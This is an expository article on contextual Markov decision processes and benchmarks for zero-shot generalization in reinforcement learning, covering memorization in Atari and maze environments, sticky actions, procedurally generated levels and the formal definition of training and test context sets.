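# Contextual MDPs and benchmarks for zero-shot generalization in reinforcement learning

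## Reinforcement learning and the problem of testing on unseen situations

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Researchers have used it to play video games, race simulated cars, steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in a fusion reactor. Biedenkapp (2026) lists these successes in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, but notes that the trained programs still typically fail in settings even slightly different from the ones they trained in, or need extra practice there. Zero-shot generalization is the ability to do well in such settings with no further training. To measure it, researchers need a description of the problem that separates training situations from test situations, usually a contextual Markov decision process, and benchmarks that supply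 both.

### The decision problem

In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner called the agent acts on an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. In a maze game, the observation might be the picture on the screen, the actions might be moves in four directions, and the reward might be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The state is the complete condition of the environment at a given step, including anything the picture leaves out. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run of the game, from a starting state to the end.

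The agent's aim is to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting makes an agent prefer the shorter of two routes to the same reward. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. On Atari 2600 games, long a standard RL benchmark, researchers report the undiscounted sum of rewards. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that most agents optimize the discounted sum, which is a different objective.

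A Markov decision process (MDP) puts these pieces into mathematical form. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as M = (S, A, R, T, p), where

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions;
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′;
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′ after taking a in s;
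- p(s₀) is the probability of starting an episode in state s₀.

"Markov" means that, under T, the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected return over the starting states. This definition covers only performance in M, so if M contains one maze, a policy that has memorized the way through that maze is a perfect solution.

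Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations O and a function φ that turns states into observations, giving (S, A, O, R, T, φ, p). Someone walking through a maze sees only what lies ahead, and places that call for different turns may look the same. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) notes that a single Atari screen doesn't show the whole state either, and its agent takes the last four frames as input. In general, a good policy for a POMDP needs some of the history of observations and actions, which it can keep in a recurrent neural network, whose memory carries over from step to step. An agent in an unfamiliar version of an environment may also need this history, because it cannot see which version it is in and the episode so far may hold the only clues.

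Many algorithms learn a value function, which gives the expected return from a state under a particular policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy learner that gathers experience with its current policy, makes several passes of limited updates on that experience, and then gathers a new batch. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues is an off-policy learner. It trains a neural network to estimate Q from random samples of a replay buffer, which stores experience from earlier versions of the policy.

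Whether an agent learns on-policy or from a replay buffer affects which states it learns from. If an on-policy learner comes to favour moving left, most of its next batch of data comes from the left side of the game. If it later favours moving right, most of the data comes from there instead. A replay buffer mixes data from new and old behaviour; in the 2013 experiments, it held the latest million frames. Two agents trained in the same environment can therefore learn from quite different sets of states.

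### Scoring an agent where it trained

In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". Researchers set some examples aside before training and score the model on those. A model that has only memorized its training photographs will do badly on the held-out ones.

For a long time, much RL research scored a policy on exactly the environment it had trained on, as Kirk and colleagues observe. Familiar examples are Atari games and the simulated robots of the MuJoCo physics engine. This habit has a basis in theory. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) note that the formal setup usually has no separate training and testing stages, since the agent's task is simply to collect as much reward as it can. That is reasonable for a program that will only ever face one environment, but few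 researchers study Atari for its own sake. They treat a high score there as evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues challenged that inference in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They defined evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation but not across the target distribution, the range of conditions the evaluation is meant to represent. They worried mainly about the algorithm's designer. Anyone with a public simulator can run an agent repeatedly, adjusting the learning rate, starting values and state representation until the algorithm suits that one environment. An extreme case is an "algorithm" for Mountain Car, a small benchmark about driving an underpowered car up a hill, that contains the best policy from the outset. It would beat every competitor that learns, without learning anything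 itself. Whiteson and colleagues called this environment overfitting, because the learning algorithm itself is fitted too closely to the environment. They kept the term data overfitting for cases where the fault lies in the function the algorithm has learned.

One way to test agents on unseen situations is to score them on many environments sampled from a distribution. In one task, the agent must hover a helicopter in wind whose velocity changes from trial to trial. The designer may know the distribution of winds and tune the agent for it, but cannot know the wind in a given trial beforehand.

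To show the benefit of testing on many environments, they built random variants of Mountain Car and two other small problems, in which the agent's observations were rescaled, shifted, inverted or otherwise distorted. They then compared three families of agents: one that adjusted itself to the range of observations it met, one that used a fixed range wide enough for every variant, and a "cheater" that received the correct range for each variant in advance. For each family, they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 variants and ran the best on 100 new ones. The self-adjusting agents beat the fixed-range agents on all three problems and roughly matched the cheaters. On a single environment they would have had no advantage, because a designer could have found the right range by experiment and written it in. They admit that they chose the variants to favour adaptation. The experiment is therefore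 good evidence that a multi-environment test can detect adaptability that a single-environment test misses, but it doesn't show how useful that adaptability is in practice.

The learned policy can overfit too, even without excessive tuning by the designer. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of between 10 and 10,000 mazes and tested them on new mazes. Training reward reached the optimum in every case, but test reward varied widely, and the agents with only 10 training mazes did badly on every type of maze. These results weaken the earlier argument that data overfitting is typically not a concern in RL because a simulator can always produce fresh data. Fresh data does not help much if it comes from the same few situations.

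Designers can also still tune an algorithm to the games used to evaluate it. A good practice on Atari is to tune on one group of games (an early proposal used five) and evaluate on the others. Castro reports that this has become less common and that papers often present results on a single set of games. In Castro's comparison of DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that builds on DQN, the ranking could change with the subset of games. Castro recommends tuning and evaluating on disjoint sets of games.

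### Three meanings of generalization

Researchers who write that an agent "generalizes" may mean any of three things.

Kirk and colleagues note that generalization in RL historically meant handling new states of a single environment. A backgammon program, for example, will meet positions in play that never came up in training, and it needs sensible estimates for them, even though the rules, board and aim are the same. This kind of generalization is still necessary, because an agent that could act only in states it had already visited would be of little use in any large problem.

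In zero-shot generalization, researchers train an agent on one set of environments and test it on another, with no training on the test set. The formal name for this task is zero-shot policy transfer. The agent may still adapt within an episode. For example, a walking robot with a recurrent policy can detect in its first few steps that the floor is slippery and shorten its stride, but it cannot use one episode on that floor as practice for the next.

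Generalization after adaptation also concerns new environments, but the agent first gets some data from them or some practice in them. This category includes work on domain adaptation and much of meta-learning, where an agent learns how to learn new tasks quickly. It also includes, in effect, the 2011 experiments of Whiteson and colleagues, whose agents kept learning for 70,000 steps in each test environment. Their case for sampling many environments also applies to zero-shot testing, but their results measure how well an algorithm learns in a new environment, not how well a policy performs there without further learning.

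Although a real machine could often be allowed some practice, Kirk and colleagues focus on the zero-shot condition, mainly because RL algorithms tend to need too much experience, and to behave too unsafely while gathering it, to learn from scratch in the real world. Engineers therefore train in simulation or on recorded data, and the policy has to be reasonably good when deployed, even if it will keep learning afterwards. Zero-shot performance also matters when engineers must verify or audit a policy before using it, because every later update may require them to do so again.

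*Before We Adapt* (2026) applies this distinction to agents that learn continually. It uses controlled changes in the physical conditions and in the form of the observations to study which factors limit zero-shot reuse of what an agent has learned. From here on, "generalization" alone means zero-shot generalization.

### A driver who learned on one road

Someone who learns to drive on a single road, where a red barn stands just before a sharp left-hand bend, might learn to steer left whenever the barn comes into view. This habit always works on that road, so more practice there would only strengthen it. On another road, where a red barn stands before a right-hand bend, the same habit would make the driver steer off the road.

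This driver lacks invariance to barns. A policy is invariant to a feature if its output stays the same when that feature changes, which is useful when the feature makes no difference to the best action. The driver also lacks training diversity, which is the number and variety of situations that a learner learns from. In RL, this covers both the versions of the environment that the agent trains on and the states it visits within them. A driver who has driven on fifty roads has seen barns before left bends, before right bends and on straight stretches.

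Practising on fifty roads may have taught the driver to ignore barns. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) give a small example of a grid world with four training versions, each with its own background colour. The colour perfectly predicts the right move along the best routes, but this correlation disappears over all the states the agent can reach. However, the experienced driver might still react to barns and do well only because most new roads resemble one of the fifty. A test on another ordinary road would not distinguish between these two possibilities.

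Kirk and colleagues use driving to show how many things can change at once. The journey can have a different starting point or destination, the weather and light can alter what the driver sees, and the road surface can alter how the car responds. Learning to ignore scenery such as barns doesn't help on an icy road, where the driver has to notice the surface and brake earlier. A habit of disregarding how the road looks could even do harm. A test with new scenery and a test with icy roads therefore require different abilities, but researchers may report either one as a test of generalization.

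To interpret a score on unseen environments, a reader therefore needs to know whether the benchmark changes the layout, the appearance, the effects of actions, or the goal between training and testing. The reader also needs to know whether a better score comes from a policy that ignores irrelevant features, from more varied training, or from varied training that led the policy to ignore those features.

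## Memorization in environments that never change

For years, the standard Atari benchmark left room for programs that memorized a sequence of actions and replayed it without using the screen as input. Similarly, the driver who learned on a single road could in principle memorize every turn of the wheel and drive it blindfolded, if there were no other traffic.

### The Brute

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), released in 2013, lets programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games through an emulator, software that imitates the original console. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that the console had no source of randomness, so in almost all of its games the starting state and the player's actions determine everything that happens. Resetting the emulator can leave its timers and memory in slightly different conditions, but the ALE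 removes this variation, so every episode begins in exactly the same state.

In an environment that never changes, an agent can do well with an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions carried out regardless of what appears on the screen. A closed-loop policy chooses each action in response to what the agent observes. The Brute is an algorithm designed to exploit the determinism of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) with open-loop play.

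The Brute keeps a tree of all the games it has played. The root is the start of the game, and each node is a history, the full list of actions and observations (screen images) up to that point. Because the game is deterministic, the actions alone determine the images, so including the images in the history adds no information. Determinism also means that the Brute needs to try an action only once after a given history to know exactly what will follow.

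At the end of each game, it works backwards from the last node to the root and updates the value of every action it took:

q(h, a) = r + max over b of q(h′, b)

Here r is the reward for taking action a after history h, h′ is the history that results, and b ranges over the actions available next. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so q(h, a) is the highest total reward the Brute has achieved so far from that point. In the next game it replays the best sequence it has found, with an occasional random action in case a different sequence scores higher. It takes these random actions less often at nodes it has visited many times, which concentrates the search on extending a few promising sequences.

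In a 2015 evaluation that Machado and colleagues cite, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In their own comparison, which used a different protocol and only five games, the Brute was well ahead of DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders after 50 million frames but behind on the other three. On Freeway, where a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road, it averaged 1.1 points against DQN's 32.2. The Brute's search relies on chance deviations that raise the score, so it probably makes little progress when the first reward is so far away. Even so, a method that could not react to the game was competitive on a benchmark meant to measure general competence.

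### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a small change to the ALE, which they called sticky actions. At each time step, the environment may ignore the agent's new action and repeat the previous one. If aₜ is the action that the agent chooses at time t, the action Aₜ that the emulator carries out is

- aₜ with probability 1 − ς
- aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

where ς is the stickiness. They recommended a value of 0.25 and repeated their five-game experiment with it, so that the algorithms both learned and played under the new condition.

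| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute collapsed because a memorized sequence rarely runs as planned. If the sequence changes action ten times, the chance that all ten changes take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Each delay may produce a history that the Brute has never encountered, leaving it with no stored sequence to follow. DQN chooses its actions from the screen, so it can continue after a delay. The disturbance is also mild for an agent that reacts, because each choice in these experiments lasted five frames, with a fresh draw at every frame until the new action took effect. A choice therefore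 failed to take effect only about once in a thousand times (0.25⁵).

Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found in *Dopamine* that sticky actions typically reduce the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, although Rainbow still outscored DQN.

Other researchers had tried to discourage memorization by varying the start of the game. Some made the agent first do nothing for a random number of steps, and others started it partway through a game that a person had played. Machado and colleagues object that the game remains deterministic from then on, so methods like the Brute still perform well. Waiting also has no effect in Freeway. They prefer sticky actions because these add randomness throughout the episode.

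Sticky actions separate the Brute from agents that respond to the screen, but a closed-loop policy can also memorize the right response to each familiar scene.

### Memorized mazes

Zhang and colleagues' maze study shows how much a neural network can store in this way. A generator produces each maze, or level, from a random seed. The agent should collect two objects worth 1 point each, avoid two worth −1 point each, and finish by taking a key worth 0.1, for a maximum score of 2.1. If it hasn't taken the key within 200 steps, it loses a point.

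To measure memorization directly, the researchers randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training levels and kept the flips fixed for each level. When the probability of a flip is one half, a diamond is as likely to subtract a point as to add one, so the agent can't learn a general rule about diamonds. It can score well only by remembering which objects add points in each maze. The test levels kept their normal rewards.

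The table gives average rewards on the simplest mazes, empty 9 × 9 rooms, for the three best agents in each condition. "Random" means the training levels had a 50% chance of being flipped.

| Training levels | Normal: training | Normal: test | Random: training | Random: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
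| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The columns for normal rewards show that the overfitting described earlier decreases as the number of training levels grows. With random rewards, the agents memorized 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. At 10,000 mazes, network capacity began to limit memorization, though larger networks raised the training score from 1.2 to 1.6.

A large capacity for memorizing did not stop the agents from generalizing when the mazes shared patterns they could learn. The convolutional networks in the table apply the same filters to every part of the image, so they tend to treat a diamond the same way wherever it is. Fully connected networks lack this built-in tendency. After training on 1,000 normal levels, they scored 1.6 on the test levels, compared with 2.0 for the convolutional networks. Enlarged convolutional networks matched or nearly matched the fully connected ones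 at memorizing random rewards, and still did better on new mazes with normal rewards.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether sticky actions or random starts could prevent the overfitting. Adding either during training improved test scores slightly, but the agents could still fit randomized levels almost perfectly. The researchers also tested whether these methods could detect overfitting, by taking agents trained without noise and scoring them on their training levels with noise added. On the simple mazes, the overfitted agents kept their high scores under sticky actions, random starts, or both.

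Recordings of individual episodes suggest why. In one training maze, a sticky action pushed an agent trained on only 10 levels one square off its route. The agent stepped back and went on to collect everything. Because it chooses actions partly at random, it had probably visited the neighbouring squares in training and learned what to do there. Even a stickiness of 0.99 did little harm, since the best move on one square is often the best move on the next. When the environment was changed to repeat the last action it had carried out, instead of the last one the agent had chosen, high stickiness ruined the scores of all agents, including the ones that generalized well.

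Random starts are a harsher test. Placed in an unfamiliar part of the same maze, the agent with 10 training levels stayed stuck in a corner until time ran out. But another agent, trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards, easily handled a new starting square. It had learned to navigate and had also memorized which objects gave rewards in each maze, so random starts did not reveal its overfitting. The researchers picked these episodes by hand to illustrate patterns in the average scores.

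Sticky actions and random starts test whether an agent can recover from a perturbation in a maze it already knows. Putting the agent in a maze with different walls and objects tests whether it can handle a new situation.

### Random rewards in continuous control

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran similar tests at about the same time on simulated physical tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or throwing a ball into a box. The random seed sets details such as the starting position or the location of the box. The researchers trained on 1 to 100 seeds and tested on 100 others.

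Agents usually needed few training seeds to generalize. Those that threw a ball at a single box generalized to new box positions after training on five seeds. When the researchers placed five boxes at random and told the agent which one was the target, 100 seeds were not enough. In a separate task, the agent uncovered a photograph or a handwritten digit piece by piece and had to classify it. A gap between training and test performance remained even with 10,000 training images. The number of seeds an agent needs therefore depends heavily on how much the seeds vary.

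Their random-reward test divides the range of one state variable, such as the angle of the pole, into three bins. Each bin's reward has a chosen probability of being multiplied by a random number between −1 and 1, which stays fixed for a given seed but differs between seeds. With one training seed, agents learned the random rewards easily. With 100 seeds, they mostly ignored the random part and learned the true reward, except when the probability was 1 and no true reward was left. In that case, their performance on the pole-balancing task collapsed.

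These agents struggled with 100 seeds, whereas the maze agents memorized 1,000 levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attribute the difficulty to their model's limited capacity. The agents may also have struggled because they couldn't tell the seeds apart. An agent can recognize a maze from its layout, but a pole at a certain angle looks the same under every seed. The researchers acknowledge that pole balancing is an imperfect test of memorization, because any positive reward for keeping the pole up teaches the agent the original task.

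In the same study, the researchers added random errors to the ball-throwing agents' observations. Without noise, agents trained on five seeds scored −52.3 on average and agents trained on two scored −74.4, where higher is better. At the strongest noise level, the five-seed agents scored −106.3 and the two-seed agents −100.0. This reversal is small and may be due to chance, but a researcher with only the noisy scores would have missed a clear difference in how well the two groups handled new throws.

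### From memorized levels to a memorized generator

When an agent memorizes its few training levels, an obvious remedy is never to show it the same level twice. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, using four arcade-style games with five human-designed levels each.

They first trained an agent on one level of their version of Zelda, a game about finding a key and escaping a dungeon. It scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four, roughly as badly as random play or worse. An agent trained on four levels at once scored high on all of them but only 1.91 on the fifth.

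They then wrote a generator for each game and gave the agent a new level in every episode. In one version, difficulty started at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.01 after each win, and fell by 0.01 after each loss. This helped most in Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers. Agents that trained only on the hardest levels learned nothing, while those that trained progressively won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty. However, these agents won none of the five levels designed by people.

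Justesen and colleagues describe this as higher-level overfitting, to the distribution of levels that a generator produces. The agents failed on one of the Frogs levels because it has a river in the starting row, which the generator never creates. The other four had layouts similar to a small group of generated levels, and the researchers could not say exactly why the agents failed on them.

Transfer to human designs went better in Solarfox, a game about collecting gems under fire. An agent trained on hard generated levels scored about 63% of the maximum on new generated levels and between 45% and 76% on human-designed ones, although this result comes from a single training run. Training on generated levels can prepare an agent for human-designed levels, but good scores on new levels from the same generator do not establish that the agent will do well on human-designed ones.

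### Atari with the game changed

Researchers can use Atari games to test agents on new situations without a level generator. Many of the original cartridges had alternative modes and difficulty settings that players selected with switches on the console. Machado and colleagues added these to the ALE along with sticky actions. 48 games have more than one combination of mode and difficulty, for a total of 414 combinations. The games' designers created these settings to entertain people, so nobody chose them to favour or hinder a learning algorithm.

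Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used 13 of these combinations from four games. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on each game's default setting, tested it on the game's other settings, and compared it with DQN trained from scratch on each of those. In a Space Invaders mode where the player's shields slide from side to side, the agent trained on the default setting scored 258.9 and the agent trained from scratch scored 753.6. In a Freeway mode where vehicles switch between two speeds, the scores were 15.8 and 29.9. Sticky actions had barely affected DQN in these two games.

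Some of the new settings are harder. One Freeway mode has more and faster traffic, and the alternative modes of Hero, a game about rescuing trapped miners, start the player at a later level. Agents trained from scratch provide a rough measure of how much difficulty contributes to a low score. In one Freeway setting, they also scored zero, so the transferred agent's failure there is uninformative.

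HackAtari, a later collection of modified Atari games first presented in *HackAtari* (2024), avoids much of this problem by making games easier. The games' original source code is proprietary, so HackAtari's developers change values in the console's memory while a game is running. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. One stops all the cars in Freeway, another removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player in Kangaroo, and a third moves the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels.

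The agents tested included DQN, PPO and some that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. The main comparison covered 17 games, with one to four variations of each. Every agent's score fell significantly on the variations. SCoBots, which are object-based agents, had the smallest drop, about 20% overall. IMPALA, a pixel-based agent with a more complex network, still averaged above the human expert level.

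To check that the variations were no harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people online. Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. The participants maintained their performance on many of the variations. The paper's title is broader than this evidence. The paper defines "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to such simplifications, and compares people, who already know what cars and roads are, with networks that have each learned a single game.

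Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. A lower score alone does not prove this, because a network may also misread a screen with unfamiliar colours. Pong provides more convincing evidence. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and earlier work had found that agents learn to use it. In the HackAtari variation, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball and both paddles look the same as before, and returning the ball is no harder, but agents that had relied on the opponent's position do worse.

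All of these agents trained with a 25% chance of repeating their previous action, the setting that Machado and colleagues recommended. This noise made it useless to memorize a sequence of moves, but the agents could still learn to watch the opponent's paddle, which was a reliable guide to the ball in every training game of Pong.

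## The contextual MDP and its training and test sets

A contextual Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical description of a family of environments that share the same actions. A number or setting, called the context, selects one member of the family before play begins. For example, the context can be the seed that a program turns into a maze, or the position of the console switch that changes the traffic in Freeway. A CMDP lets researchers state exactly which members an agent trains on and which ones they use to test it.

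### Two ways of writing the definition

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the CMDP with commercial websites in mind. Visitors behave differently depending on their age, location and device, and the site's operator often doesn't know these details. The software has to infer the kind of visitor from the pages that person opens, and choose content to match. Their definition is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is the set of contexts, S and A are the states and actions that all contexts share, and M is a function that assigns an ordinary MDP to each context c:

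M(c) = (S, A, Rᶜ, Tᶜ, pᶜ)

The superscripts mean that the rewards, transitions and starting states can all depend on the context. Hallak and colleagues borrowed the word "context" from contextual bandits, simpler problems in which the learner sees a new context before every choice. In a CMDP, the context stays the same for a whole episode.

They studied a case with a few possible contexts, all hidden from the learner. Their algorithm sorts past episodes into groups that seem to share a context. It spends the first part of each new episode gathering evidence, assigns the episode to a group, and then acts on what it knows about that group. In a simulation with five contexts, the sorting failed when episodes were shorter than about 4,000 steps and almost always succeeded at 8,000. There was no separate test, because the same few contexts kept recurring.

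Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, use a different form of the definition, which Kirk and colleagues adopt and extend. It places the context inside the state. Each state s is a pair (u, c), where u is the underlying state, such as the positions of the objects in a game, and c is the context. The full CMDP is

(U, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(u | c), p(c))

where U is the set of underlying states and p(c) is the probability of drawing context c. At the start of an episode, the environment draws c from p(c) and then draws the first underlying state from p(u | c). After that, u may change at every step, but c may not. Formally, the probability of moving from (u, c) to (u′, c′) is zero whenever c′ differs from c.

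Hallak and colleagues had considered including the context in the state but rejected the idea. Since the context never changes, the enlarged set of states splits into separate pieces with no transitions between them, and a single table of transition probabilities would be mostly zeros. They preferred a smaller table for each context. Their objection matters less for neural networks, which don't store such tables. An advantage of including the context is that the whole family becomes one large POMDP, so established results about POMDPs apply to it.

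The context can affect an episode in four places, which match the changes in the earlier driving example:

- **State variation:** p(u | c) depends on the context, as with a different starting point.
- **Observation variation:** φ(u, c) depends on the context, as with different light or weather.
- **Dynamics variation:** T depends on the context, as with an icy road.
- **Reward variation:** R depends on the context, as with a different destination.

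Kirk and colleagues count random events such as sticky actions as randomness in T, even though the seed behind them could be treated as a context, because nobody can choose the random events that a machine will meet in the real world.

### The training set, the test set and the objective

To make a training environment, researchers choose a subset of the contexts, C_train, and restrict the CMDP to it. The restricted version keeps the same rules but only draws contexts from the subset:

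p_train(c) = p(c) / Z if c is in C_train, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the contexts in C_train, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A second subset, C_test, defines the test environment in the same way.

In zero-shot policy transfer, the agent interacts with the training environment for a fixed number of steps or episodes and produces a policy π. The objective is the policy's expected return in the test environment:

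J(π) = the average of R(π, M(c)) over contexts c drawn from p_test

Here R(π, M(c)) is the expected return of π in the environment that c selects. Computing the same average over p_train gives the training return, and the generalization gap is the training return minus J(π). The policy takes the entire history of the current episode as input, so it can adapt within that episode.

The game Maze from Procgen, a suite of games with procedurally generated levels, shows what each symbol stands for in practice.

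| Symbol | Meaning in Maze |
|---|---|
| C | All the seeds that the level generator accepts |
| p(c) | An equal chance for every seed |
| M(c) | The level that seed c generates |
| u | The positions of the walls, the goal and the player |
| p(u \| c) | The starting layout for seed c |
| A | 15 possible actions |
| O and φ | Colour images of 64 × 64 pixels, and the program that draws them |
| T and R | The rules of movement, and the reward for reaching the goal |
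| C_train | A fixed set of 200 seeds |
| C_test | All the seeds |
| Training budget | 25 million steps |

If the generator accepts N seeds, each has probability 1/N, so the 200 training seeds together have probability 200/N. Under p_train, each training seed has probability 1/200. Each Procgen game is a separate CMDP, so training an agent on Maze and testing it on another game falls outside this transfer problem.

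The test set in this protocol includes the 200 training seeds, which makes little difference to the score when N is very large. Weltevrede and colleagues instead require that the training and test sets share no contexts. With only a few dozen contexts in total, allowing overlap could change the score considerably.

### Observed, hidden and controllable contexts

The definition leaves open whether the agent can see the context. If every observation includes c, the context is observed; otherwise it is hidden. In many real problems, the agent observes only part of the context. Kirk and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where each patient is a context. The doctor knows the patient's age and medical history but not exactly how that patient will respond to a drug.

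Biedenkapp uses a small example to show how much a hidden context can matter. The example has two actions, numbered 0 and 1, and two contexts, numbered the same way. The reward is 1 if the action and context have different numbers, and 0 otherwise. The state looks identical in both contexts. A policy that sees the context can earn the reward every time. Without the context, a policy can't tell which action is better at first, so if the contexts are equally likely, either first action earns 0.5 on average. In a longer episode, an agent that remembers its first action and reward can work out the context and choose correctly from then on.

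Seeing the context helps an agent only if the context's value is informative. For example, an agent can compare a friction coefficient of 0.3 with the coefficients it trained on. But it learns nothing about a maze from the seed 4,817, because neighbouring seeds can produce completely different mazes, and the picture on the screen is much more useful to it than the seed.

A context observed during training may also be unavailable afterward. In a simulator, engineers can give a robot the exact friction of the floor. On a real floor, the robot may not have that value, so a policy that relies on it would lack one of its inputs.

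Kirk and colleagues define another variant in which the context is controllable, meaning the learning algorithm may change how often each training context comes up. For instance, it could practise difficult levels more often, provided they all come from C_train. A controllable context differs from a controllable factor, which is a property such as friction that the experimenter can set directly. In Maze, an algorithm could choose among its 200 seeds even though neither it nor the experimenter can set the corridor width.

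Hidden-parameter MDPs, introduced in 2016, are closely related to the CMDP. In these MDPs, a hidden number drawn from a distribution changes the transitions, as when a robot carries an unknown payload. A later generalization lets the number change the rewards as well. The CMDP also allows the context to be visible and to affect the observations and starting states, so it can describe a new background or a new maze.

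### What can link training contexts to test contexts

The definition does not require the MDPs in a family to resemble each other. Suppose each context is a room with ten unmarked buttons, one of which opens the door. The correct button is chosen independently for every room, and the agent may press only one. This is a valid CMDP, but learning the right button in 200 rooms does not help the agent choose in the next one. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the CMDP structure alone almost certainly cannot support any guarantee about learning, and that every solvable problem relies on some further assumption.

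One common assumption is that the training and test contexts come from the same distribution, as they do in Procgen. This rules out some failures at test time, but a small sample of training contexts can still be insufficient. In the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the agents trained on 10 levels failed on new mazes from the same generator. The rooms with ten buttons could also all come from one distribution. The assumption fails when an agent trains in simulation for use in reality, because the simulator's generator doesn't produce real floors.

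Other assumptions concern the structure of the family. A block MDP assumes that a large set of observations comes from a smaller set of underlying states, and that each observation belongs to only one state. For example, thousands of photographs might show the same bend in the road, some with a red barn and some without, and all require the same steering. An agent that learns to group the photographs by bend can ignore the barn. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2020 method that uses this assumption to separate relevant from irrelevant features, and describe it as a rare example of explicitly exploiting such structure. A factored MDP assumes that the state consists of parts with few direct influences on each other, so an agent that has learned how one part works can reuse that knowledge when another part changes.

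Generalization can also be hard when the environments are very similar. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, studied families of environments whose members have the same states and actions, nearly the same rewards and transitions, and a shared policy that is close to optimal from the starting state. They proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can find a policy that does well across such a family using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the length of an episode and the number of features that describe a state and action. The result holds even if each environment is easy to solve separately and the learner can query a simulator about any state.

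They then strengthened the condition, requiring the shared policy to be close to optimal from every state, including ones a good driver would never get into. Under this condition, they found an efficient algorithm for families whose members share the same deterministic transitions. The impossibility proof shows that some difficult families exist, not that any particular benchmark is one of them. Still, a designer can't assume that an agent will transfer well just because two environments have similar rules and the same best route.

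### Why a visible answer can still be uncertain

The best policy for training may be a poor choice for the test, even when the training and test contexts come from one distribution and every observation contains all the necessary information. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. In every zoo, it can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. After training in a limited number of zoos, it can read their maps perfectly, so following the map earns the highest training return. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

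The problem is fully observed because the map always contains the answer, but the robot can't be certain how to read an unfamiliar map. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge.

The epistemic POMDP starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all the CMDPs that the agent might be facing. Evidence D from the training contexts rules out some of these CMDPs and makes others more likely, which gives the updated distribution P(M | D). At the start of each episode, one candidate M is drawn from this distribution and used until the episode ends. The agent sees the state but doesn't know which M applies. Each M is a complete family of contexts, such as one possible rule for reading every map, rather than a single level.

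Ghosh and colleagues proved that if the prior is correct, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this POMDP. The best policy for new contexts is therefore the optimal policy for the POMDP, which generally needs memory, even though a fully observed MDP always has an optimal policy without it.

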